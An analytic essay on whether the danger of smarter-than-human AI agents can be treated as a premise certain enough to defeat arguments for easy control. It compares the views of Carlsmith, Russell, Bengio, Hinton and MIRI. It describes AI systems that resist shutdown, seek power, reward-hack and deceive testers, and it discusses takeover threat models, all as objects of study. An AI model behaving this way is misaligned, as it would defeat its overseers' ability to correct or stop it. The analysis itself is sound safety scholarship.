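# The Danger of Smarter-than-Human Agents as a Fixed Premise

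## The claim and the move it is used to make

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) think that creating AI agents more capable than humans is dangerous. Some are surer of this than of any premise in any argument that such agents will be easy to control. When they meet such an argument, they reject its conclusion and infer that a premise is false, sometimes before they can say which one. They treat the danger as a datum, a claim certain enough to count against any argument that contradicts it. It may deserve that standing, or it may be an intuition that feels certain because the people who share it have seldom had to defend it.

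In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, briefly stated the belief. He wrote that people should approach the choice to create agents much more intelligent than themselves with "extreme caution", and compared building such agents to playing with fire. He offered this as a backdrop to the debate before setting out a detailed argument with six premises about incentives, engineering and deployment. The backdrop is much less specific than the argument. It includes no date or type of machine, and Carlsmith thought it would apply similarly to new biological agents.

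### Agents, superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

An agent is a system that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, guided by a model of the world. In Carlsmith's example, someone who wants to travel to New York buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. Each step depends on an understanding of how the world works, including the fact that late passengers miss their flights. Software can be an agent too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes AI agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. A chatbot can draft an itinerary, but an AI agent with a browser and a payment card can also book the flight, and book another if the airline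 cancels.

Superintelligence means an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and strategy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system would come close if it could run a drug company's research better than its best scientists, and its finances and lobbying better than the people now in charge of them. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini suggest "supercapability" as a more apt word in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. In their account, the case for danger requires only that a system be very good at the tasks that bring power. It does not depend on a single quantity called general intelligence, or assume that the system is conscious or has humanlike desires.

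Carlsmith sets the bar lower still, at systems that outperform the best humans at *some* such tasks, for example scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, so on his view the danger could begin well before superintelligence. He also gives a reason to think that human ability is nowhere near a ceiling. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock ticks about two billion times a second. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain must fit inside a skull. Speed and size alone do not produce intelligence, but the comparison makes it hard to assume that physical limits will stop machines at the human level.

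An AI system is aligned when its objectives and behaviour fit what its makers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without anyone having meant harm, because of how developers make these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central technique, the system attempts a task without being given instructions for how to do it, and receives a score called a reward. The training process then modifies the system to earn more reward next time. Bales and colleagues describe a system that designers trained on a boat-racing video game and rewarded for in-game points. It steered the boat in circles, collecting points over and over, and did not win the race, because the reward did not match what the designers wanted.

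A sound reward does not remove the problem. In another experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which suited every situation in training because they helped against the monsters, but it kept picking them up in new places that had no monsters. Both cases are harmless, and an observer could see the fault by watching the screen. Part of the worry about superintelligence is that the same kind of fault could occur in a system whose plans its makers cannot follow or cannot interrupt.

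Loss of control is a lasting state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. An operator who shuts down a faulty trading program after it has lost a fortune still had control of it. The operator would have lost control if the program had copied itself to servers in a dozen countries and nobody could find and stop all the copies, even if it had not yet lost any money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines loss of control as occurring when general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition for emergency planning and adds that even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction. The outcomes would differ in severity, and in one of them humanity is permanently marginalized.

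Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) surveys the current literature and finds that writers often do not explain what control is or what exactly people would lose. This complaint is fair, and it bears on how certain anyone can be of the danger, since a vague claim is easy to feel sure of when each reader can fill in the version that seems most obvious. The paper also argues that humans could lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupted human affairs badly enough.

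The reason people give for treating smarter-than-human agents as a special hazard combines the four ideas. Carlsmith contrasts these agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but does not work against the people cleaning it up. A capable agent with a misaligned objective might work against people trying to contain it, because many objectives are easier to reach with more power and without interference. Some people support this worry by pointing to gorillas, whose survival now depends on human choices.

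### Three statements that cannot all be true

Here, an optimistic argument is any argument that superintelligence will be easy to control or safe by default. A good example is "AI is easy to control", an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, quotes and answers it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Part of their reasoning starts from child-rearing. Parents and teachers cannot observe or edit a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and they still raise mostly decent adults. AI developers can read and directly adjust every weight in a system (the weights are the numbers that fix its behaviour). They can also run an experiment, reset the system's memory and run it again, so that the system cannot adapt to its testers. Pope and Belrose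 argue that if crude tools work fairly well on people, much better tools should work very well on AI, including AI that is more capable than people.

Someone who finds this persuasive, and who also thinks that smarter-than-human agents are plainly dangerous, has a problem. These three statements conflict:

1. The premises of the optimistic argument are true.
2. If those premises are true, humans will keep control of superintelligence without unusual effort.
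3. Creating smarter-than-human agents is plainly dangerous, because humans could well lose control of them.

Any two of the statements are consistent, but all three are not. Someone who accepts the premises, and accepts that easy control follows from them, cannot also believe that loss of control is a real danger. To keep that belief, they would have to reject a premise or deny that the conclusion follows.

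One way to resolve the conflict is to accept that AI will be easy to control. A reader checks the premises about weights and repeatable experiments, finds them well supported, agrees that the conclusion follows, and stops believing in the danger. This is how arguments normally change minds. The belief may have been natural before anyone looked closely at how developers train AI systems, but on this view there is now better evidence against it.

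The other option is to keep believing in the danger and reject a premise. The reader reasons that if all the premises were true, humans would easily keep control, but they will not, so at least one premise is false. This inference is valid, but it doesn't identify which of the three or four premises is false. The reader may look for the faulty premise or simply trust that it exists.

A reader might also try to grant the premises but deny that easy control follows from them. Byrnes does something like this. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that controlling AI has an easy technical solution, and he still expects a catastrophic AI takeover to be likely, because competition and poor coordination could keep developers from using it. This objection shows that the argument has an unstated premise, that the people who build powerful AI will apply the methods that keep it under control. With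 that premise added, easy control does follow, or comes much closer to following, and the reader again has to either accept it or reject one of the premises.

Byrnes makes a second criticism of the same sort. He agrees that developers can inspect and adjust all the weights of a language model, and says this alone should not make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. He doubts the further assumption that the most powerful future systems will be trained much as current language models are. He expects a different design that keeps learning while it works, and a reset-and-repeat experiment would be less informative for such a system because it changes as soon as it starts doing anything.

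Byrnes is making an ordinary criticism, in which he names the premises he thinks are weak and gives reasons that Pope and Belrose can contest. Someone who takes the danger as given can conclude, if they are right to do so, that some premise is false before anyone has identified which one or argued against it. They can conclude the same about every other optimistic argument, including those nobody has written yet. This appeals to people who are tired of answering one argument after another, but it is also the reason to be wary of the move, because a person who reasoned this way about every firm belief would never learn anything from an argument.

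Bales and colleagues discuss a less technical optimistic argument, which is that humans create AI systems and so control their form. It adds that catastrophe would be bad for business, so companies have a motive to invest in safety. They find these suggestions reasonable in principle but doubt that they will be easy to carry out, since misaligned behaviour may be hard to foresee before a system is in use. This argument can be put into the same three statements, with the premise about business motives replacing the one about weights.

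### The Moorean shift

G. E. Moore faced arguments that nobody can know whether an external world exists. He answered by holding up his hands. "Here is one hand, and here is another," he said, and since hands are external things, external things exist. The philosopher William Lycan recalls that Moore called this a "perfectly rigorous" proof. Moore was more certain that he had hands than of any premise the sceptics had offered, so he concluded that at least one of their premises was false. Philosophers call this a Moorean shift, which means rejecting a premise of a valid argument because one is more certain that its conclusion is false than that the premise is true.

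"Moorean" is an analyst's label for a pattern of reasoning. A person can reason this way about AI without having heard of Moore, and the label does not give her argument any of his authority. She needs to be certain of her premise. Moore (1962) held that his proof worked only because he *knew* its premise to be true, and did not merely believe something that was by no means certain. He could see his hands in front of him, but nobody has yet been able to observe whether humans can control a superintelligence, so certainty that it would be dangerous has to come from something other than observation.

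Formal arguments for AI risk are an awkward source of support for treating the danger as a fixed premise. Some of them already assume the loss of control. Häggström (2021) defends the standard argument for existential risk against two critics, Müller and Cannon, and quotes their formal version of it, whose first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect "and it would be out of human control". Such an argument cannot make anyone more confident that humans would lose control, since it assumes they would. Others argue for the danger step by step, but Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments as aiming at plausibility, not proof or very high probability, and report little consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. A conclusion supported only by merely plausible premises is a poor candidate for a datum. Anyone who uses the danger in a Moorean shift therefore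 needs to explain why it is more secure than the detailed arguments for it, perhaps because it depends on fewer assumptions.

The claim that smarter-than-human agents are dangerous has a cautious reading and a stronger one. Carlsmith's call for extreme caution requires only that loss of control be a serious possibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned about AI, goes much further. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, its research scientists believe that smarter-than-human AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if developers build it this decade. The cautious claim is much easier to be sure of, but it rules out less. Pope and Belrose call their 1% "a tail risk worth considering", and a reader could accept that figure and still think a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction calls for great care. The prediction of catastrophe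 contradicts their essay outright, but it needs far more support before it can defeat their arguments. The question is therefore whether the danger is certain enough to overturn arguments for easy control, and on which reading.

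## Who treats the danger as given, and how firmly

Some people who warn about smarter-than-human machines say there might be a problem, and others say everyone will die. They also differ in whether they assume the danger or argue for it. The people who make the boldest predictions have published long arguments for them, while those who find the danger close to self-evident usually claim much less.

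### From Turing to Ngo

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility of danger from thinking machines when very few computers existed, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. His purpose was to question the common claim that nobody can make a machine think, and he mentioned the danger only at the end. In the lines that Häggström quotes, Turing called it "probable" that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers", and added that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control".

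Turing inferred loss of control from a hedged premise about machines' ability. He did not explain in these lines why abler machines would take control instead of continuing the work people gave them. Nor did he call the outcome a catastrophe or ask anyone to prevent it. Häggström traces the first premise of the standard argument to this lecture, so later writers have come to assume the loss of control that Turing inferred.

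In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a separate lecture that the BBC broadcast on 15 May, Turing (1951) mainly defended the description of digital computers as brains. He also imagined in passing that people might keep thinking machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought our species would still feel humbled.

In a 2015 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also replied to people who would rely on an off switch. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a reference page that collects statements of this kind, quotes his reply. He asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this than we are.

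Bostrom makes an ordinary objection to an optimistic argument by giving a reason to doubt one premise, that operators can always cut the power. He says in the passage that an off switch would be poor protection against a superintelligent agent if it were hostile, but not that it would be hostile. Someone who expected AI systems never to resist their operators could agree with the whole passage.

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the danger as a starting point. In a passage that AI Impacts also quotes, he wrote that two species which both want to be dominant "are going to have conflict", but he gave no argument there that AI would want dominance. He inferred that a merger of humans and AI, perhaps through electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot, was "probably our best-case scenario", rather than that nobody should build the machines.

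The computer scientist Stuart Russell comes closer than any of them to calling the danger obvious. In the AI Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, a clip from a longer interview, he said that "it doesn't take a genius" to see that someone who makes a thing smarter than themselves "might have a problem". He treats this as needing no argument, but he claims only that there might be a problem, which leaves open that it could be solved.

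Russell argued that people cannot in practice write down everything they care about, so the objective they give a machine will probably be wrong in some respect, and that a machine that takes its objective as certain will keep pursuing it whatever people tell it. He compared such a machine to the god who granted King Midas's wish, which turned Midas's food and family to gold along with everything else he touched. Russell thought Turing was wrong about the off switch for a similar reason, since a sufficiently intelligent machine would not let anyone use it.

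Russell also proposed that developers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that when someone says "don't do that", the machine learns something about its real objective and defers. He called this point "absolutely central to solving the control problem". So he thinks the danger is obvious for machines of the usual design, but argues that a different design would be safer. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he called the issue "the gorilla problem" and asked whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy.

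Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the reasoning its other common name, the second species argument, in 2020. In the lines that AI Impacts quotes, he wrote without qualification that AI systems will eventually be more capable than humans at the tasks that let humans keep control. He made the rest conditional, writing that if these systems do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo called the argument plausible.

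### Playing with fire

Carlsmith's 2021 report is the best example of adopting the danger as a stance and then examining it. People often support the stance by comparing humans with chimpanzees, an argument Carlsmith judged "suggestive, but far from airtight". He thought the most important objection was that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will be able to steer much of the process that produces AI. He granted this but wrote that "some worry about playing with fire persists".

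The worry therefore remains even without the argument that people usually give for it, and a critic could fairly ask what supports it. Carlsmith answers that intelligent agents can transform an environment in pursuit of their objectives, as humans have transformed the Earth. If people release much more of that ability into the world, he thinks it "reasonable to wonder how well we will be able to control the results". This reason is broad and supports a modest conclusion. Somebody who plays with fire may well not get burned, and Carlsmith used the phrase while estimating about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 (he later raised this to more than 10%).

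Carlsmith even warned that the stance might mislead and published a list of ways it could be confused, which people who treat a belief as given do not usually do. Most human power belongs to countries, corporations and other groups, which depend on technology and culture that no individual could have produced. An agent much more intelligent than one person may therefore not be the right thing to be careful about, and Carlsmith thought a full account would need more detail than he had given.

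Carlsmith's later statement of the case, in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), is shorter and no firmer. From the single premise that artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with abilities as broad as a human's) would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, he concludes, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes "the intuition pump", a philosopher's term for an imagined case that draws out a judgement without proving it. He uses this version when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. With more time, he might add that people could not stop superintelligent systems whose goals conflicted with theirs.

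The word "scary" commits Carlsmith to very little, since a stranger who turns out to be friendly can be scary at first. He spends most of the essay on what the frightening story leaves out, and says he wishes that meeting a new kind of mind could be more a time for wonder. But he also discusses Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence round his camp, and died when a bear attacked him. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but doesn't think this made them safe.

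Carlsmith's conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more revealing than either text, because Patel put a series of optimistic arguments to him. Patel suggested that AI systems could absorb values early, as children do from their parents, and so never come to want something very different from what their trainers want. Carlsmith replied that people should aim for this and that it might work. When Patel said that the standard stories make AI systems as hostile as possible, Carlsmith agreed that discussions of AI risk often assume intense conflict between agents whose values differ only somewhat. He said he was much more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, partly because AI systems may be able to help with safety research before they are capable of taking over, but he added the condition that "you have to try really hard".

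"I'm not here to tell you 90% doom", Carlsmith said. His basic reason for concern was that once there are beings vastly more powerful than humans, whether humans keep any power will depend on what those beings choose to do. Patel answered that he expects the US government to protect him because of laws and incentives, whatever its motives. Carlsmith said that one can hope for this too, "but there is a concern". He let Patel's arguments affect how likely he thought a catastrophe was, but he still thought there was reason to worry.

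### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, have warned the public about its dangers since 2023. That year, both signed a statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Hinton has mostly expressed his view as a probability. MIRI's *The Problem* quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, which he called "a reasonable number". In April 2024 he said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He could consistently hold both views, because only the 10% figure is limited to 20 years. Neither is a certainty like Moore's that he has hands. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction in that period thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it,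 so he can't reject an argument merely because it concludes that we will survive. He could still reject an argument that put the risk at practically nothing.

In mid-2024, Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that it is "a very simple and indisputable fact" that nobody currently knows how to make an AGI or a superintelligence behave as its developers intend and not turn against humans. This is a claim about the state of research, and it does not imply that such a system would turn against anyone, since a machine might behave well without its makers knowing how to ensure it. On whether it would, Bengio poses a question: if there are entities that are smarter than humans and have their own goals, are we sure they will act for our well-being?

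Bengio then gave a general reply to the arguments for not worrying, which also applies to arguments he had not yet heard. Because the basic case for danger is compelling "even without certainty", and because so much is at stake, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He finds that most of these arguments fall well short. Someone who reasons this way can reject an argument for complacency without refuting it, and in that respect Bengio treats the danger as given while he listens to the other side.

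But Bengio's reply differs from a Moorean shift, which would infer that an optimistic argument must have a false premise. He says that a merely persuasive argument isn't enough when a mistake could be fatal, and that strong enough evidence would satisfy him. He also answers the arguments individually. Some people say that companies will build only well-behaved systems because they have every reason to. He replies that profit and safety can conflict, and cites drug companies before the US had a drug regulator. Others trust in laws and instructions. He replies that a system asked to reach a difficult goal within approximate rules will tend to find loopholes, much as corporate lawyers do. He thinks that researchers may yet discover a method of control, and calls for a massive effort to find one.

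Bengio also complains that many of his opponents' arguments are really "intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger" and who offer no convincing chain of reasoning. The complaint may well be fair, but it would apply equally to anyone who felt certain that there is a danger and could not say why. Bengio's post is stronger because he explains why he sees a danger.

### Hard calls and easy calls

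The firmest statements come from MIRI. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes its opening, "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem", and notes that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Even if taken seriously, the statement is a claim about how people will behave, since Yudkowsky added that humanity would not "even try very hard". A reader could agree with that and still think the problem fairly easy to solve for anyone who tried.

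MIRI's *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025, calls human extinction the default outcome and says that MIRI's research leadership would put the probability above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. It presents this as the conclusion of an argument. It says that AI will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals persistently, because solving long problems in a world full of surprises requires persistence. The document also expects those goals to be wrong, since training shapes a system's behaviour without giving developers a way to put a particular goal inside it. Finally, it argues that such a system would have reason to stop humans from interfering, whatever its goal.

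The authors give reasons for each of these steps, and each can be disputed. They come closest to dismissing contrary arguments in advance when they discuss possible solutions. They doubt that even a well-funded crash programme would identify a method that works, partly because of the research community's record and partly because no safe test can reproduce the situation in which a system really could take over. They would have the same doubts about any new plan before reading it. But a critic can answer these objections, for example by arguing that tests on weaker systems might carry over better than MIRI expects. The authors also accept that AI could in principle be built without these defects.

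Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the prediction to a general readership in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares don't hedge this prediction with "might" or "probably", but they limit it to superintelligence built with such techniques and understanding rather than applying it to superintelligence as such.

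*Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the title of their book's introduction as "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". The distinction explains how someone could be surer of an outcome than of how it will come about. Predicting that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt is an easy call, even though nobody can make the hard call of where each molecule will go. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes their comparison with Stockfish, a chess program. Anyone can predict that it will beat a human player without knowing any of its moves. In the same way, they say, people can be confident that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing what technology it would use.

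If the comparison holds, it provides what a Moorean shift about AI needs, which is a reason to be more confident in the danger than in the detailed stories about it. But the easy calls about superintelligence lack the long record of past cases that supports predictions about Stockfish or melting ice. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Lincoln Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the results, which range from the prediction that your next lottery ticket will not win to the prediction that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. Quirk readily accepts that artificial minds will come to exceed human ones and that a superintelligence *could* defeat humanity. He is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve the people who built it. The label "easy call" covers all of these claims, but it is much better justified for some than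 for others.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of an easy call that failed. When a plane broke up in the air in 1972, anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant on board, would die, but she survived. They offer the case as a ray of hope, and it also shows that they do not regard an easy call as infallible.

Reviewers disagree about whether they argue well enough for their easy call. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that they do not argue for their thesis at all and offer only "a completely abstract argument". Judging by the summary from AI Frontiers, this is too harsh. They argue that the way developers train AI systems is likely to produce strange goals, and they use the human taste for sucralose, a sweetener with no food value, to illustrate how a process can select for one thing and produce another. A fairer question is whether this reasoning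 supports the claim that everyone will die, or only that everyone may well die. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who admires the book, says in his *Book Review* that he would add the word "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees.

Alexander, in *Book Review*, describes a split between MIRI and people he calls incrementalists, who prefer a moderate, cautious approach because it keeps them on speaking terms with governments and the industry. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and would respond to a plain warning. Alexander thinks both sides honestly believe what they say, and each also happens to think its own message is better publicity. If he is right, the difference in tone is more than tactical, and people who share the worry disagree about how firm it should be.

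### Who holds the danger fixed

A person can be very confident in the danger without using it to dismiss arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident, but they wrote a book arguing their case and an online supplement that answers questions and objections chapter by chapter. They would have had little reason to write either if they thought the danger was too obvious to need support.

In one passage, however, they ask readers to keep a belief despite an argument that may have beaten them. They address readers who cannot tell whether the first counterargument they hear defeats the book's case, and they hope these readers can at least tell that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". Quirk quotes the passage and finds it quite persuasive.

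This has much of the structure of a Moorean shift, since the reader may keep the judgement without answering the counterargument. But that judgement is far weaker than the one in the book's title. Accepting it requires only doubt that safety is obvious, which most people who put the risk at a few per cent would share. A Moorean shift would also conclude that the counterargument has a false premise, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares only tell the reader not to relax.

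Speaking for himself, Quirk goes further. He is not sure a superintelligence would use its power against humans, but he asks "who cares whether those probabilities are 10%, 50% or 90%?" and says we should not build one in any case. He treats the decision to stop as fixed and lets the forecast vary across most of its range. He thinks it is dangerous enough that a superintelligence would greatly exceed us and *could* defeat us. An argument that AI will probably serve its makers would not change his mind unless it pushed the risk well below 10%, and he doesn't say whether it would even then.

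Outside observers sometimes attribute a much more rigid view to the worried side. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft essay posted for comment, divides the debate into "prophets", who expect disaster, and "wizards", who think there are too many unknowns to predict anything. According to the essay, the prophets find it obvious that the superior intelligence is always in control, so humans lose control as soon as AI is more intelligent than they are. Anyone who believed this would treat the danger as completely fixed, because how developers train or test a system could make no difference. Russell, Carlsmith and Bengio do not believe it, since they all think the way people build AI matters. Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe it either, judging by their conditions about current techniques.

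A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post about the formal argument that Häggström defends, made a similar point. The commenter took the first premise to mean that superintelligence would *definitely* be out of human control. They said few people who worry about AI believe this, and could recall only one exception, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

None of these people names Moore in the statements discussed above. The comparison is an interpretation of how some of them reason, and it fits Quirk and the one passage from Yudkowsky and Soares best. Even there the likeness is partial. Moore concluded that the sceptics were wrong, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares, where they come closest to his method, ask readers only to doubt that all will be well.

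## Weak and strong readings of the claim

When people call smarter-than-human agents obviously dangerous, they can mean at least four things. These are the four grades of the claim, from weakest to strongest:

1. Caution: people should take great care before building smarter-than-human agents, and be willing to wait until they understand them better.
2. Serious risk: if people build such agents, the probability that humans lose control of them is too high to ignore.
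3. Likely loss: if people build such agents before solving certain problems that are now unsolved, humans will more likely than not lose control.
4. Near-certain loss: if people build such agents with present methods, humans will almost certainly lose control, with a probability above 90%.

Caution is advice about what to do, and the other three are forecasts. Near-certain loss is a forecast about what present methods would produce at a much higher level of ability, not about present systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the finding of this year's International AI Safety Report that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Someone who believes in near-certain loss can agree with that finding.

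Each claim implies the next weaker one only with a further assumption. Near-certain loss of control with present methods implies likely loss only if other methods people might use before the problems are solved would be no safer. Likely loss implies a serious risk only if there is a fair chance that somebody will build too early. A person who expected every developer to wait could think that building too early would be disastrous and still put the overall risk near zero. A serious risk calls for caution only if losing control would be very bad and care can make it less likely. Most people who worry about AI accept all these assumptions, so those who believe a stronger claim usually believe the weaker ones too.

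Accepting a weaker reading does not commit a person to a stronger one. Someone can favour great caution without thinking that loss of control is likely, and can think the risk is serious without thinking that present methods are bound to fail.

### What each claim rules out

Caution about smarter-than-human agents can be right even if they turn out to be easy to control. A guard who finds an unattended package at a railway station is right to clear the platform and send for a specialist, even if the package turns out to hold somebody's lunch, because nobody knew that beforehand. Such caution therefore does not contradict the conclusion of an optimistic argument.

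To show that caution is wrong, someone would need information before the agents exist. For example, developers might come to understand these agents well enough to predict their behaviour. Someone could also argue that waiting does too much harm. If advanced AI would cure many diseases, people would die because of a long delay, and a person who gave this enough weight could reject caution without disputing any forecast about control.

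The claim that the risk is serious is about probability, so it can be correct even if control turns out to be easy, just as a forecast of a 10% chance of rain can be correct if the day stays dry. But it conflicts with *confidence* in easy control, because nobody can consistently accept a 10% chance of losing control and be 99% sure that control will be easy. One superintelligence that stayed under control would do little to refute the claim, since even with a 10% risk we should expect that result nine times out of ten. A critic would need good grounds for a very low probability, such as a well-tested account of how training shapes a system's objectives.

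Likely loss contradicts any optimistic argument that assumes the unsolved problems do not matter, but an optimist can accept it and still expect ordinary engineering to solve them in time. Similarly, an aircraft designer can agree that a new plane would crash if nobody fixed its control system, and still expect the test programme to fix it. Refuting likely loss would require showing that humans usually keep control even when these problems remain unsolved. A single success would be weak evidence here too, because even if the chance of losing control were 60%, we would expect people to keep it four times in ten.

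The claim that loss of control is nearly certain most directly contradicts Pope and Belrose's argument, which relies on the tools developers already have for reading and adjusting a system. It is also the easiest of the four readings to refute by experience. A good outcome would have only a 5% chance if the probability of losing control with present methods were 95%, but a 90% chance if that probability were 10%. One clear success would therefore be eighteen times as likely on the milder forecast, and most people would abandon the stronger one. However, nobody could repeat the test if the pessimists were right, and a clear success would be hard to recognize. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system might behave well long after its release because open attempts to gain power were not yet worth the risk of detection.

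### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how someone can accept the weaker claims and reject the stronger ones. He estimated the probability that AI agents would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The agents he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and they understand what gaining and keeping power would do for them. He divided the catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened, so that he could multiply the probabilities.

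| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
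| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six premises.

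The third and fifth premises lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thought that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a great deal, and that ordinary tests would expose many faults unless a system was actively deceiving its testers. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less than the disempowerment of everyone on Earth. He also expected people to have had some warning by then, though he was pessimistic about whether countries would coordinate.

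He did not treat the numbers as precise. When he ran the same calculation with low and high figures, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind.

Carlsmith's 5% allows for the possibility that people may not build these systems by 2070, including a 35% chance that nobody would be able to. It is therefore not his probability that humans would lose power if people did build them. To compare his view with the claim that loss is likely, we need to assume his first three premises, which are that people can build such systems, have strong reasons to, and find it much harder to make them safe than to make them attractive. His figures for the fourth and fifth premises then give a 0.65 × 0.40 = 26% chance that nearly all of humanity loses power. Carlsmith did not publish that figure, but it follows from those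 he did. To get above 50%, he would have needed to put those two premises at about 71% each.

Carlsmith therefore rejected likely loss, at least for the complete and permanent disempowerment that his premises describe. Loss of control could be somewhat more probable, because it can be partial or temporary. He imagined a system that had made so many copies of itself that people could not destroy them all without an extreme measure such as shutting down the internet. Humans might then share power with it, having lost control of the system but not of everything else. He did not say how probable this was.

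He accepted that the risk was serious and that caution was warranted. He wrote that his main point was the "disturbingly substantive risk" of humanity losing power to AI within his readers' lifetimes or their children's, not the specific numbers.

Some readers thought the method had pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post where he shared the report, objected that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there will be none, which seemed an awful lot when the world "just looks like" one where the catastrophe happens. Eli Lifland made a more specific complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith estimated how likely each step towards catastrophe is. Lifland thought this framing could bias everyone towards lower numbers, and that it might be better to estimate how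 likely humanity is to reach a state where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. He reran the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. In his reply on the *Draft report* post, he also pointed out that a single overall guess has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Both criticisms are reasonable, and neither method shows that loss is likely. The commenter's impression may be correct, but another reader could have the opposite one.

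Open Philanthropy also asked outside readers to assess the report, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their comments. Their estimates of the probability of the same catastrophe ranged from far below 1% to more than 77%. They had all read the same argument, so people can understand the case for danger and still disagree about which of the four claims it supports.

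In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his 2021 total to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the six premises. In November 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This is his latest public figure, and it has no 2070 deadline. It could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so it does not show whether he now thinks that outcome is likely.

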